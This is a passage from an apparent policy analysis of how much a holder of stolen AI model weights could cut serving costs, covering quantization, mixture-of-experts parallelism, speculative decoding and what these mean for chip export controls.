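The replacement may also be worse than its score suggests. Developers can tune a small model for a popular test, or the test questions can end up in its training data. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks behind the capability estimates and found signs consistent with this kind of contamination in six. Without those six, the estimated yearly fall in price was only 29 to 32 per cent, depending on the statistical method. A thief who wants all of the stolen model's abilities can't assume that a cheaper model with the same test score has them.

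Better serving software does reduce c. It changes how the chips process requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it. At first sight, the MIT estimate of 3-fold algorithmic progress might seem to measure this. But Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Their earlier post lists more of the methods that have made AI cheaper, and many of them require a new model:

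| Source of savings | Can the holder use it on the stolen weights? |
|---|---|
| Better training data | No, it requires training again |
| Overtraining: training a small model for longer than usual so that it needs fewer parameters | No, it produces a different model |
| Distillation | No, it produces a different model, though the holder can use the stolen one as the teacher |
| Mixture of experts | Only if the developer built the stolen model this way |
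| Attention designs with a smaller cache | Usually only if the developer built them in, although engineers can refit some finished models |
| Quantization, speculative decoding and better scheduling of requests | Yes |

Some of these savings are built into the stolen model. If it is a mixture of experts, the holder pays less to run it from the first day. This sets the starting value of c but doesn't make c fall afterwards.

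The earlier post also suggests that new models produced most of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues separated improvements that reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given score from those that reduce the cost of running each parameter. Someone with fixed weights can do little to reduce the number of parameters, so the decline in cost per parameter is a better guide to how much they could save. The researchers found that this cost fell relatively little among high-quality models.

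This version of the study used mid-2025 prices for models of different ages. It found that, at a given level of performance, open models were about 3 to 12 times cheaper for each year later they were released. All the hosts had access to 2025 hardware and software, whichever model they were serving. If they used these equally well for old and new models, the trend reflects changes in the models themselves and almost entirely excludes progress in serving software. But hosts may put less effort into optimising old models, which would make new ones look more efficient by comparison.

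The earlier post also found that prices for input tokens, which a model processes, were falling almost twice as fast as prices for output tokens, which it generates. A blended price that counts three input tokens for every output token can therefore exaggerate the savings for a thief running software agents that reason at length, because those agents generate so many output tokens.

### The number that matters for chip controls

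Using the wrong rate greatly changes the conclusion. In the earlier example, the holder started with 10 million running copies and the developer's side with 100 million. At Roodman's 13-fold a year, the holder would reach 100 million in 11 months. At the MIT group's 3-fold a year for algorithmic progress, it would take 25 months. If only half of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, worked on unchanged weights, the rate would be 1.7-fold a year and it would take just over four years. The one-half is illustrative, because none of these studies measured the share.

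Prices could not keep falling 13-fold or even 3-fold a year for long on the same weights. DeepSeek-V3 has an arithmetic ceiling of about 27,000 tokens a second on an H100, so a chip that produces 2,000 tokens a second can improve at most 13.5-fold without a change to the model or the number format. One year at Roodman's 13-fold rate would use up nearly all of that, and the 3-fold rate would reach the ceiling in about two years and four months. Prices can keep falling for longer because each new model can need less arithmetic per token, which raises the ceiling, but the owner of one finished model cannot raise its ceiling this way.

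The better number for this argument is the gain in throughput on unchanged weights:

gain = tokens per second per chip after the change ÷ tokens per second per chip before it

The comparison has to use the same chips, type of requests and reply speed, and answer quality must not fall. Methods that slightly lower answer quality need a separate check, because weaker answers offset some of the gain from running more copies of the model.

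Zhu's figure of a 7 per cent annual fall in the price of the same model looks like an estimate of this gain, but companies can become much more efficient without changing their list prices. Prices for open models move more freely. In Epoch's data, the price of Llama 2 13B fell from 35 cents per million tokens in December 2023 to 22 cents in April 2024, a drop of 37 per cent in about four months. The weights hadn't changed, but the drop could have come from better software, newer chips or hosts undercutting one another. Separating these causes requires measuring how many tokens the same chips produce before and after each software change.

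## How much is saved by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits?

Quantization, storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, can be applied to stolen weights as they are, but the rounding errors may make the model's answers worse.

### Rounding a block of weights

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, but a 4-bit number can take only 16. Engineers reduce the resulting rounding error by dividing the weights into small blocks and giving each block its own scale factor. In the most common 4-bit floating-point formats, each weight is stored as one of the codes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Multiplying the code by the block's scale factor gives an approximation of the original weight.

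Take a block of four weights, the largest of which is 0.60. A scale of 0.10 matches this weight to the largest code, 6:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Nearest code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

Suppose the last weight is 2.40 instead. The scale has to rise to 0.40, and the other three weights are rounded to 0.20, −0.40 and 0. This single outlier makes the first weight two-thirds too large and rounds the third to zero.

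Smaller blocks limit the damage but need more scales. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. The rival MXFP4 format has one scale for every 32 weights and needs only 4.25 bits, but its scales must be powers of two, so in the example above it would have to use 0.125 or 0.0625 instead of 0.10. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that two simple corrections shrink MXFP4's accuracy gap to NVFP4 from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent on average. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) found that copying NVFP4's additional scale for a whole table of weights generally made MXFP4 less accurate.

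Engineers can quantize a finished model without retraining it. A standard method called GPTQ rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel some of the error. It needs only some sample text to determine which errors matter. *Replay the Curvature* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) improves on GPTQ by testing how each possible rounding scale would affect these later adjustments. The improved method used 255 sample documents and took 2.7 hours on eight chips to quantize the weights of a model with 397 billion parameters, a negligible amount of computing for a holder with 100,000 chips.

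The alternative is quantization-aware training, which uses rounded weights during training so that the model works well with them. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes keeping a precise 32-bit copy of the weights, rounding it to 4 bits for each calculation, and applying the training corrections to the 32-bit copy. Someone with stolen weights could do this too, but it requires training data and far more computing than rounding a finished model.

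### How many chips the weights need

For DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, the weights alone need the following:

| Bits per weight | Memory | Fewest 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 9 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 5 |

NVFP4's scaling factors raise the last figure to 377 GB, which still fits on five chips but leaves little room for users' caches. The 16-bit row is hypothetical. DeepSeek published the model in an 8-bit format, so anyone who downloaded it already had the saving from 16 bits to 8.

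Any chip can get the memory saving, because software can store weights in 4 bits and convert them back to a format the chip can calculate with. For Qwen-2.5 72B on one H100, going from 8 to 4.5 bits per weight cuts the time to read the weights from 21.5 milliseconds to 12.1 and increases the space for caches from 8 gigabytes to 39.5. The arithmetic takes as long as before, so the chip's maximum output stays at 13,700 tokens a second, but the chip reaches it with 166 users instead of 295, if their caches fit.

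Measured speedups can look much larger because they often start from 16 bits. In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) served Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on NVIDIA's L40S, a chip with less memory than the H100. With short conversations, each chip produced 4.8 times as many tokens at about 3 bits as at 16 bits, and 6.2 times as many at about 2 bits. Going from about 3 bits to about 2 therefore added only 29 per cent. Someone who steals a model already stored in 8 bits has less left to gain, because the model already has part of the speedup over 16 bits.

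### Which chips can calculate in fewer bits

To speed up the arithmetic, the chip must multiply low-precision numbers directly. Each multiplication combines a weight with an activation (an intermediate number the model computes as it processes text), so engineers have to quantize both. Activations are harder to round well because they and their outliers change with every input.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 4-bit weights in its experts but uses 8-bit activations. According to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), the activations must also be 4-bit before the model can use the faster 4-bit circuits in Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation of chips.

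The H200 and the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, belong to the same generation as the H100. They can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers but not 4-bit ones. Blackwell, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, added 4-bit floating-point circuits.

| Chips | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit floating-point arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | Integers only | No |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 and H20 | Integers and floating point | No |
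| NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin | Integers and floating point | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | Integers only | No |

Integers handle data with a wide range less well than floating-point numbers do, but Huawei's chips lose little by using them at 8 bits. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) explains that with 8-bit integers, the Ascend 910 computes about as efficiently as it would with dedicated 8-bit floating-point circuits.

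Storing weights in 4 bits is more awkward on these chips. The Ascend 910B, one version of the 910, has fast units for multiplying tables of numbers and slower ones for jobs such as converting between formats. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) identifies converting the stored weights as a bottleneck, which can use up some of the time saved by reading fewer bytes.

Huawei is working on 4-bit arithmetic with its own format, HiF4. In *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found that HiF4 avoided the collapse in accuracy they saw with 4-bit integers. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes how the format suits Ascend's circuits but includes no speed measurements.

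A holder limited to Hopper chips (the H100's generation) or the Ascend 910 gets the memory saving from 4-bit storage but can't calculate any faster than at 8 bits. A developer with Blackwell chips also gets faster arithmetic. A B200, a leading Blackwell chip, does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. If the developer's fleet in the earlier example has ten times the holder's 8-bit computing power, its advantage could approach twenty to one on work limited by arithmetic. This assumes that the developer's whole fleet is Blackwell and that 4-bit activations don't make the answers too inaccurate.

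### What rounding does to the answers

Careful quantization to 8 bits barely lowers a model's scores. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that reason at length before answering, using mathematics, science and programming questions and allowing answers of up to 32,768 tokens. None of the four models built on Alibaba's Qwen lost as much as one point in average score when the best 8-bit method was applied to weights, activations and the KV cache.

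At 4 bits, the outcome depended on what they quantized. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74.5 at full precision:

| What they quantized | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Weights to 4 bits | −0.8 |
| Weights to 3 bits | −3.2 |
| Weights, activations and cache to 4 bits, best method | −2.3 |
| Weights, activations and cache to 4 bits, plain MXFP4 | −12.2 |

The losses were concentrated in the hardest questions. With everything at 4 bits and the best method, the model lost 4.2 points on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. With 3-bit weights, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, lost 15 points on the competition problems, while one trained to imitate another model's reasoning lost 10. Frontier models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so results from models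 trained by imitation may understate how much frontier models would lose.

The full-size DeepSeek models seem to perform about as well with 4-bit weights as with 8-bit weights. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, with compressed copies on nine benchmarks. The average score was 83.5 for the official 8-bit service, 82.7 with 4-bit weights, and 83.0 with a mixed format that averages 3.6 bits and gives more bits to the most sensitive parts. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs on the hardest tests.

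Quantizing activations has become safer since Liu and colleagues' study, at least for answers of moderate length. Ding and colleagues put both the weights and activations of Qwen3.5-397B into the 4-bit format NVFP4. Their method kept 99.4 per cent of the original model's average score over seven benchmarks, compared with 96.7 per cent for ordinary GPTQ. But this average weights every question equally, so the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the science exam used in the price studies, barely affect it. On that exam, the score fell from 55.1 to 52.5 with their method and to 46.0 with ordinary GPTQ. They also limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so they did not test how well 4-bit activations work over the much longer reasoning of current models.

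Quantization can also make a model's output longer. Liu and colleagues found that mild quantization hardly changed output length, but aggressive quantization increased it, especially in small models. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52 per cent of failures, a quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Quantization most affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which may start another line of reasoning.

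Longer answers use up some of the savings. Dadgarnia and colleagues tested a widely available 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond. It wrote 66 per cent more tokens than the original, and its score fell from 58 to 46. A holder who looked only at tokens per second would overestimate how much more useful work the chips could do.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on long-document tasks, such as finding a fact in up to 128,000 tokens of text. The 8-bit methods lost less than one point on average, while three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. Losses varied widely between models. In a multilingual search test, the worst method lowered Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 59 percentage points but did not reduce that of the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B. These are 2024 models, so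 the exact losses may not carry over to newer ones. Because losses differed between models and were often larger outside English, whoever holds a stolen model would need to test it on their own tasks and in their own language.

### Some models already come in 4 bits

Several leading developers have already made this saving before publishing their models. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes three examples:

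- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has expert weights in MXFP4.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stores most of its experts as 4-bit integers.
- DeepSeek's 4-bit release stores most of its experts in 4 bits and most other parameters in 8.

Kimi K2 Thinking keeps its more sensitive parts, such as attention, at higher precision and stores only its experts in fewer bits. This still saves a lot because the experts hold most of the weights. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in his post *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model takes up 594 gigabytes, while the earlier Kimi K2 takes up 1.03 terabytes, about 1.7 times as much.

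Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page claims a lossless twofold speedup in "low-latency mode". Reading the weights takes much of the time in that mode, which is meant for fast replies, so the speedup doesn't mean the same chips can serve twice as many users.

Later releases also use low-bit formats. Dadgarnia and colleagues describe Kimi K2.5 as natively 4-bit, and NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with experts in 4 bits and other parameters in 8. If someone steals a closed model in a format like these, its starting cost already includes the saving. A thief can still gain that saving by quantizing only if the stolen weights are in 8 or 16 bits. Even then, the developer can quantize the same model and has better data for testing the result.

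Converting future models to fewer bits may save less, because developers can also train models in 4 bits from the start. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion words and word fragments. Its prediction error stayed within about 1.5 per cent of an 8-bit version's, and the two models scored similarly on most benchmarks.

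### Below 4 bits

Numbers stored in 4 bits can be halved in size only twice more before reaching 1 bit, and both halvings are difficult. Dadgarnia and colleagues describe an "error wall" at 3 to 4 bits, below which simple rounding methods degrade badly. At a little over 2 bits, GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-70B's average score on five everyday reasoning tests from 79 to 57. With their own method, which repeatedly tries alternative roundings, the score was 76.

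They also reduced Kimi K2.5's main expert weights from 4.5 bits to 2.13. Accuracy in searching the longest texts fell by only about one point, and programming scores rose, but GPQA Diamond fell from 89 to 77. They attribute part of this loss to sample text that was mostly mathematics and code, and they found a much smaller gap when they used more varied text with a later Kimi model. Very low precision may therefore preserve performance on some tasks while reducing it on others in ways that are easy to miss.

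The limited memory of domestic chips can push a holder towards these lower precisions. Zhao, Shen and colleagues calculated that 4-bit DeepSeek-R1, with room for 32,000 tokens of text, needs 71 gigabytes on each of eight chips, but the Ascend 910B has only 64. Their mixed format fits because it needs 59 gigabytes per chip. The holder could instead spread the 4-bit model over more than eight chips.

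For a large service, even perfect compression of the weights would have a limited effect, because the users' caches also need memory. The earlier example had sixteen H100s serving DeepSeek-V3, with 10,000 tokens of text in each conversation. Applying different precisions to all the weights, and leaving the caches unchanged, gives these upper estimates:

| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Memory left for caches | Conversations at once | Gain over 8 bits |
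|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 671 GB | 609 GB | 870 | |
| 4.5 | 377 GB | 903 GB | 1,290 | 1.5-fold |
| 2.13 | 179 GB | 1,101 GB | 1,570 | 1.8-fold |
| 0 (theoretical limit) | 0 GB | 1,280 GB | 1,830 | 2.1-fold |

Each pass still reads the full memory in about 24 milliseconds, so total output rises in proportion to the number of conversations if nothing else slows the chips down. The gain depends on how much of the memory the weights occupied at first. On nine chips, 8-bit weights leave only 49 gigabytes free, and moving to 4.5 bits gives seven times as much room for caches. When one set of weights is spread over 160 chips, the same change adds only 2 per cent. Quantizing the caches would help in that case, as would the more efficient forms of attention discussed later.

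## Why are sparse models cheap to run only at scale?

A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic because each token uses only a small part of the model, but chips run it efficiently only when they serve thousands of requests together.

### Inside a mixture of experts

After the attention step, each layer of a language model passes the token through a second, usually much larger block of weights. In a dense model, every token uses the whole block. In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, the block consists of 257 small networks called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. A small table of weights, called the router, scores the other 256 for each token, and the eight with the highest scores process it too. The layer then adds up the experts' outputs, with higher-scoring experts counting for more.

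*DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) points out that the router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, not just once per question as people often assume. One answer can therefore draw on nearly all the experts.

Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the totals are:

parameters stored in experts = 58 × 257 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion

expert parameters used per token = 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion

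Attention and the other parts that every token uses add about 14 billion parameters to each figure, bringing the model to 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active per token. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B uses 11 times as many parameters per token, yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows DeepSeek's base model beating it on most benchmarks. But DeepSeek-V3 needs more memory than Llama, because any token might need any expert, so all the experts must stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and Llama takes up 405 gigabytes.

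### Why the batch has to be 32 times larger

For a dense model, where every request uses every weight, an H100 needs a batch of about 295 to make full use of its arithmetic. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts, so an expert receives on average one token in 32:

batch needed = 295 × 256 ÷ 8 = 9,440 requests

A small batch leaves some experts unused. Each token has a 31 in 32 chance of missing any particular expert. With a batch of b requests, Mazurek and Schreiber therefore expect the number of routed experts in use in each layer to be

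256 × (1 − (31/32)^b)

The table applies this formula to DeepSeek-V3, with Qwen-2.5 72B as the dense comparison and one byte per parameter for both:

| Batch | Routed experts in use per layer | Tokens per expert in use | Weights read per token, DeepSeek-V3 | Weights read per token, Qwen-2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 37 GB | 72 GB |
| 32 | 163 | 1.6 | 13.6 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 128 | 252 | 4.1 | 5.2 GB | 0.56 GB |
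| 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 0.66 GB | 0.07 GB |
| 9,440 | 256 | 295 | 0.07 GB | 0.008 GB |

For a single user, the sparse model needs less reading than the dense one, which helps explain why a $10,000 server can run DeepSeek-V3 at a usable speed. With 32 users, it needs six times as much reading per token as Qwen, though it does only half the arithmetic. The formula assumes that the router uses all experts equally. But the router picks some experts more often, so a small batch uses fewer different experts than the formula predicts. This probably explains why Mazurek and Schreiber measured a higher speed than they predicted for a batch of 32.

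A batch of 9,440 conversations also needs a lot of memory. If each conversation is 10,000 tokens long, the caches take up 6.6 terabytes and, together with the weights, fill 92 H100s. The sixteen H100s in the earlier example can hold only 870 such conversations, so each expert gets about 27 tokens per pass, less than a tenth of what it needs.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

Operators get large batches by putting different experts on different chips, a method called expert parallelism. In each layer, a chip first does the attention step for its own users, whose caches stay in its memory. It then sends each token's representation to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Those chips run the experts and send the results back, and the first chip combines them. This exchange repeats in all 58 expert layers for every new token.

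Spreading the experts over more chips leaves more of each chip's memory for users' caches. On 16 chips, the experts take up 41 of each H100's 80 gigabytes. On 72 chips, they take up about 10, even with some experts duplicated. In both cases, each chip also needs about 11 gigabytes for its own copy of the attention weights. The space left for caches therefore roughly doubles, from 28 gigabytes to 58.

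But Mazurek and Schreiber calculate that expert parallelism sends about nine times as much data between chips as the main alternative, which splits every expert across all the chips. Operators can hide much of the resulting delay by dividing the batch in two, so that the chips calculate for one half while they exchange data for the other. This also works better at scale. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the free serving program SGLang, reports a 25.5 per cent gain in decode with 256 requests per chip but a 27 per cent loss with 32. Halving an already small batch leaves each expert with too little work.

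Uneven demand for experts also wastes chip time, because all the chips wait for the busiest one. The SGLang team added 32 duplicate experts per layer and rearranged the experts to spread the load, which made decode 2.54 times as fast. However, they planned the arrangement using the same kind of text as in the test. A real service's mix of requests changes, so its operator has to keep measuring which experts are busy and moving them. Uneven load was still slowing SGLang more than a year later, according to LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026).

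### What real services achieve

DeepSeek has published figures from its live service. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. DeepSeek could reuse saved caches for 56 per cent of the input. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* describes groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode. Each decode chip produced 1,850 tokens a second, enough for about 92 running copies at 20 tokens a second each.

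But the service also needed chips to read prompts. DeepSeek used about 1,814 H800s on average that day, so output across the whole service averaged 1,072 tokens a second per chip. That is enough for 54 running copies per chip, compared with the 100 assumed in the earlier example of the two fleets. With DeepSeek's 2025 software and mix of requests, the holder's 100,000 chips would run about 5.4 million copies instead of 10 million.

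About two months later, the SGLang team came close to DeepSeek's speed on 96 H100s, using software that anyone can download. With 2,000-token prompts, 72 of the chips produced 2,785 tokens a second each, but each user received only about ten tokens a second, half the speed of a running copy. With 4,000-token prompts, each chip produced 2,172 tokens a second and each user received 18, but this test only simulated the small drafting model it relied on. The team also tested prefill and decode separately, as if the other phase had unlimited chips, so a complete service would produce less per chip. The team behind vLLM, a rival free program, reports 2,200 tokens a second on each H200.

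Huawei's results come from the CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910 chips through a fast network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a test with 96 chips for prefill and 160 for decode. Each Ascend 910 contains two processors, so the decode group had 320 processors, each holding one expert per layer. With about 4,000 tokens of earlier text, each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second while each user received 20 a second. When Huawei required answers more than three times as fast, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. These are Huawei's own measurements, and they assume that a drafter's guesses are right 70 per cent of the time. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) later reported 2,400 tokens a second per chip, again with 20 a second for each user.

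NVIDIA's H20 has 15 per cent of the H800's 8-bit arithmetic speed. Yet LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that H20s at the Chinese company Ant Group produced about 713 output tokens a second per chip, a third of what the H100s produced with prompts of similar length. Limiting a chip's arithmetic speed therefore reduced its output much less than proportionally, because decode depends so heavily on memory.

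NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the cabinet of 72 linked chips, is much faster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 9,087 tokens a second per chip with 8-bit experts and 13,386 with 4-bit experts, again with 2,000-token prompts.

The table compares these results with each chip's arithmetic ceiling for DeepSeek-V3, calculated the same way as the H100's ceiling earlier. The GB200 ceilings use Microsoft's figure of 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and half that for 8-bit.

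| Decode test | Prompt or earlier text | Tokens per second per chip | Arithmetic ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, H800, live service | 4,989 tokens | 1,850 | 27,000 | 7% |
| SGLang, H100 | 2,000 | 2,785 | 27,000 | 10% |
| SGLang, H100, simulated drafter | 4,000 | 2,172 | 27,000 | 8% |
| Huawei, Ascend 910 | 4,096 | 1,943 | 20,000 | 10% |
| SGLang, H20 | 4,096 | 713 | 4,000 | 18% |
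| SGLang, GB200, 8-bit experts | 2,000 | 9,087 | 68,000 | 13% |
| SGLang, GB200, 4-bit experts | 2,000 | 13,386 | 135,000 | 10% |

Engineers can't recover all the remaining 80 to 90 per cent. The ceiling leaves out attention, so DeepSeek's live service reached closer to 14 per cent of what was possible for conversations of that length. Even in isolated tests cited by Mazurek and Schreiber, the experts' arithmetic reached only 78 per cent of the advertised speed, attention 66 per cent and the network 80 per cent. The remaining losses come from reading caches, waiting for other chips and batches that are too small.

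Still, software can raise output considerably on the same chips. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports results for DeepSeek-V4 Pro on the GB300, the GB200's successor. At about 50 tokens a second per user, throughput per chip rose from 2,200 tokens a second in April 2026, when the model came out, to 11,200 in June, with the same weights and type of chip. But the April version was the first attempt at serving a new model, and the June version added a drafter, so throughput is unlikely to keep rising fivefold every two months.

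Long prompts can cancel these gains. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 produced at most 226 tokens a second per chip with 128,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. The older GB200 was about sixty times as fast with 2,000-token prompts.

### A large fleet and a few scattered chips

A holder with a large fleet of well-connected chips can get nearly all the benefit of sparsity. A DeepSeek prefill group and decode group together need 176 chips, so the holder in the example, with 100,000, could build more than 500 such pairs. It would also need enough requests to fill the batches, but either software agents or human users could supply them.

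Each chip produces much less in a small group. When the SGLang team ran DeepSeek-V3 on groups of sixteen H100s with an older method, each chip produced about 540 tokens a second, compared with 2,785 in the larger group. At those rates, 100,000 chips in groups of sixteen would do the work of about 19,000 in larger groups. Part of the difference came from better software in the larger group. LMSYS attributes much of the gain to batches four times as large. In a comparison by NVIDIA, spreading the experts over 32 chips produced up to 1.8 times as much output per chip as using a smaller group.

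Long conversations also reduce the batch size that a small group of chips can handle. Mazurek and Schreiber ran DeepSeek on 32 H100s and found that the caches no longer fit in memory once the batch exceeded 1,024 requests. With 32,768 tokens per conversation, they calculate a limit of about 279 requests, which would give each expert about nine tokens per pass.

The location of chips therefore matters as well as their number. Smuggled chips are less useful for serving a large sparse model if they are split into small lots at different sites, because data has to move between experts dozens of times per token and an ordinary internet connection is far too slow for that. A state that can bring the chips together in one data centre with fast networking avoids this problem.

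Rack-scale systems such as the GB200 NVL72, which export controls are meant to keep from China, widen the gap further. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the NVL72 with servers that use the same generation of chips but have fewer fast links. In a May 2026 test, the NVL72 produced up to 4.4 times as much output per chip when each user received 125 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis recommends it for speeds of 75 to 200 tokens a second. A holder that needs only 20 tokens a second would probably lose much less by going without one.

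SGLang's H100 and GB200 results give a rough estimate for slower speeds. The GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, but with 8-bit experts it produced 3.3 times as many tokens, or about 1.3 times as many per unit of computing power. If the developer's side had only GB200 cabinets and the holder had only H100s, an advantage of ten to one in H100-equivalents would become about thirteen to one in output. With 4-bit experts on the GB200s, it would be nineteen to one. The links between the chips don't account for all of the gain, since the GB200 also has more than twice the H100's memory.

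Controls on NVIDIA's cabinets don't stop China from building its own. Huawei gained only 6 to 9 per cent from overlapping calculation with communication because, it says, its network leaves less waiting time to hide. But with prompts of about 2,000 tokens, an Ascend 910 produced 2,360 tokens a second, about a sixth of the GB200's best result. A Chinese holder of a stolen model can therefore have fast connections between its chips and still need several times as many chips.

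### What a thief can and can't change

Expert parallelism doesn't change the weights, so someone with a stolen sparse model can use the technique from the start. DeepSeek and the SGLang team published their tools, but that person would have to adapt them to an unfamiliar model and find out which experts are busiest.

Making a dense model sparse is much harder, because its weights were all trained to work together on every token. If an engineer split its layers into experts and used only a few for each token, the model would lose most of the calculations it relies on. Repairing this would mean training a router and retraining the experts, probably on a very large amount of text. A holder short of chips would struggle to spare the computing for that. It could shrink a sparse model by removing experts, but that produces a different and possibly weaker model.

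A stolen frontier model is probably sparse already. This is an inference from published models and from the savings sparsity offers, because developers of closed models often keep their designs secret. Many leading published models are sparse, including DeepSeek's, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. TechInformed reports that frontier models from OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI are too, but doesn't say which OpenAI models it means. If the stolen model is sparse, its holder has the savings from the start and can't gain them again.

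A thief also needs more chips to run even one copy of a larger sparse model at data-centre speed. Mazurek and Schreiber note that Kimi K2, which has more experts than DeepSeek-V3, leaves less memory for users on the same chips. At one byte per parameter, a model ten times the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take up 6.7 terabytes, so its weights alone would fill the memory of 84 H100s. The sixteen chips that could run a stolen DeepSeek-V3 for a small hacking operation could not hold this larger model, even at 4 bits per parameter.

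## When does speculative decoding save chips, and when only time?

Speculative decoding lets a model generate several tokens per pass instead of one. It changes neither the weights nor the quality of the answers, so whoever holds a stolen model can use it. Published speedups range from about 2 to 6 times, but most come from tests with one user at a time. A service that already keeps its chips busy gains much less and can end up producing less output.

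### Draft, check, accept or resample

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed the method independently. A cheap "drafter" guesses the next few tokens of the answer, so that the large model can process them side by side, as it does with a prompt:

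1. The drafter proposes a few tokens, say four.
2. The large model processes all four in one pass. This gives its own probabilities for the token at each drafted position and for the one after the last.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, q/p), where q is the probability the large model gave that token and p is the drafter's.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, with probabilities proportional to q − p for the tokens where q is larger. If it accepts the whole draft, it picks a fifth token from the large model's last set of probabilities.

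Each pass therefore produces between one and five tokens.

The replacement rule keeps the answers faithful to the large model. Suppose the next word can only be "tea" or "coffee". The large model gives each a 50 per cent chance, but the drafter gives tea 70 per cent:

| | Drafter (p) | Large model (q) | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
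| Coffee | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The software always accepts coffee but accepts tea only five times in seven, and it replaces rejected tea with coffee. In general, the probability that a token is drafted and accepted is the smaller of p and q, and replacements bring the token's total probability up to q, so a bad drafter wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse.

In practice, tiny rounding differences can still change an answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that average answer length varied with the drafting method, but it varied just as much when they used no drafter and changed only the batch size.

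### How many tokens each check produces

Let α be the chance that the software accepts a drafted token, given that it accepted the ones before, and γ the number of drafted tokens. If α is the same at every position, the average number of tokens per check is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

The 1 is the token the large model itself always supplies. In the example above, the software accepts 80 per cent of drafts, so α = 0.8. With γ = 4, each check produces (1 − 0.8⁵) / 0.2 ≈ 3.4 tokens.

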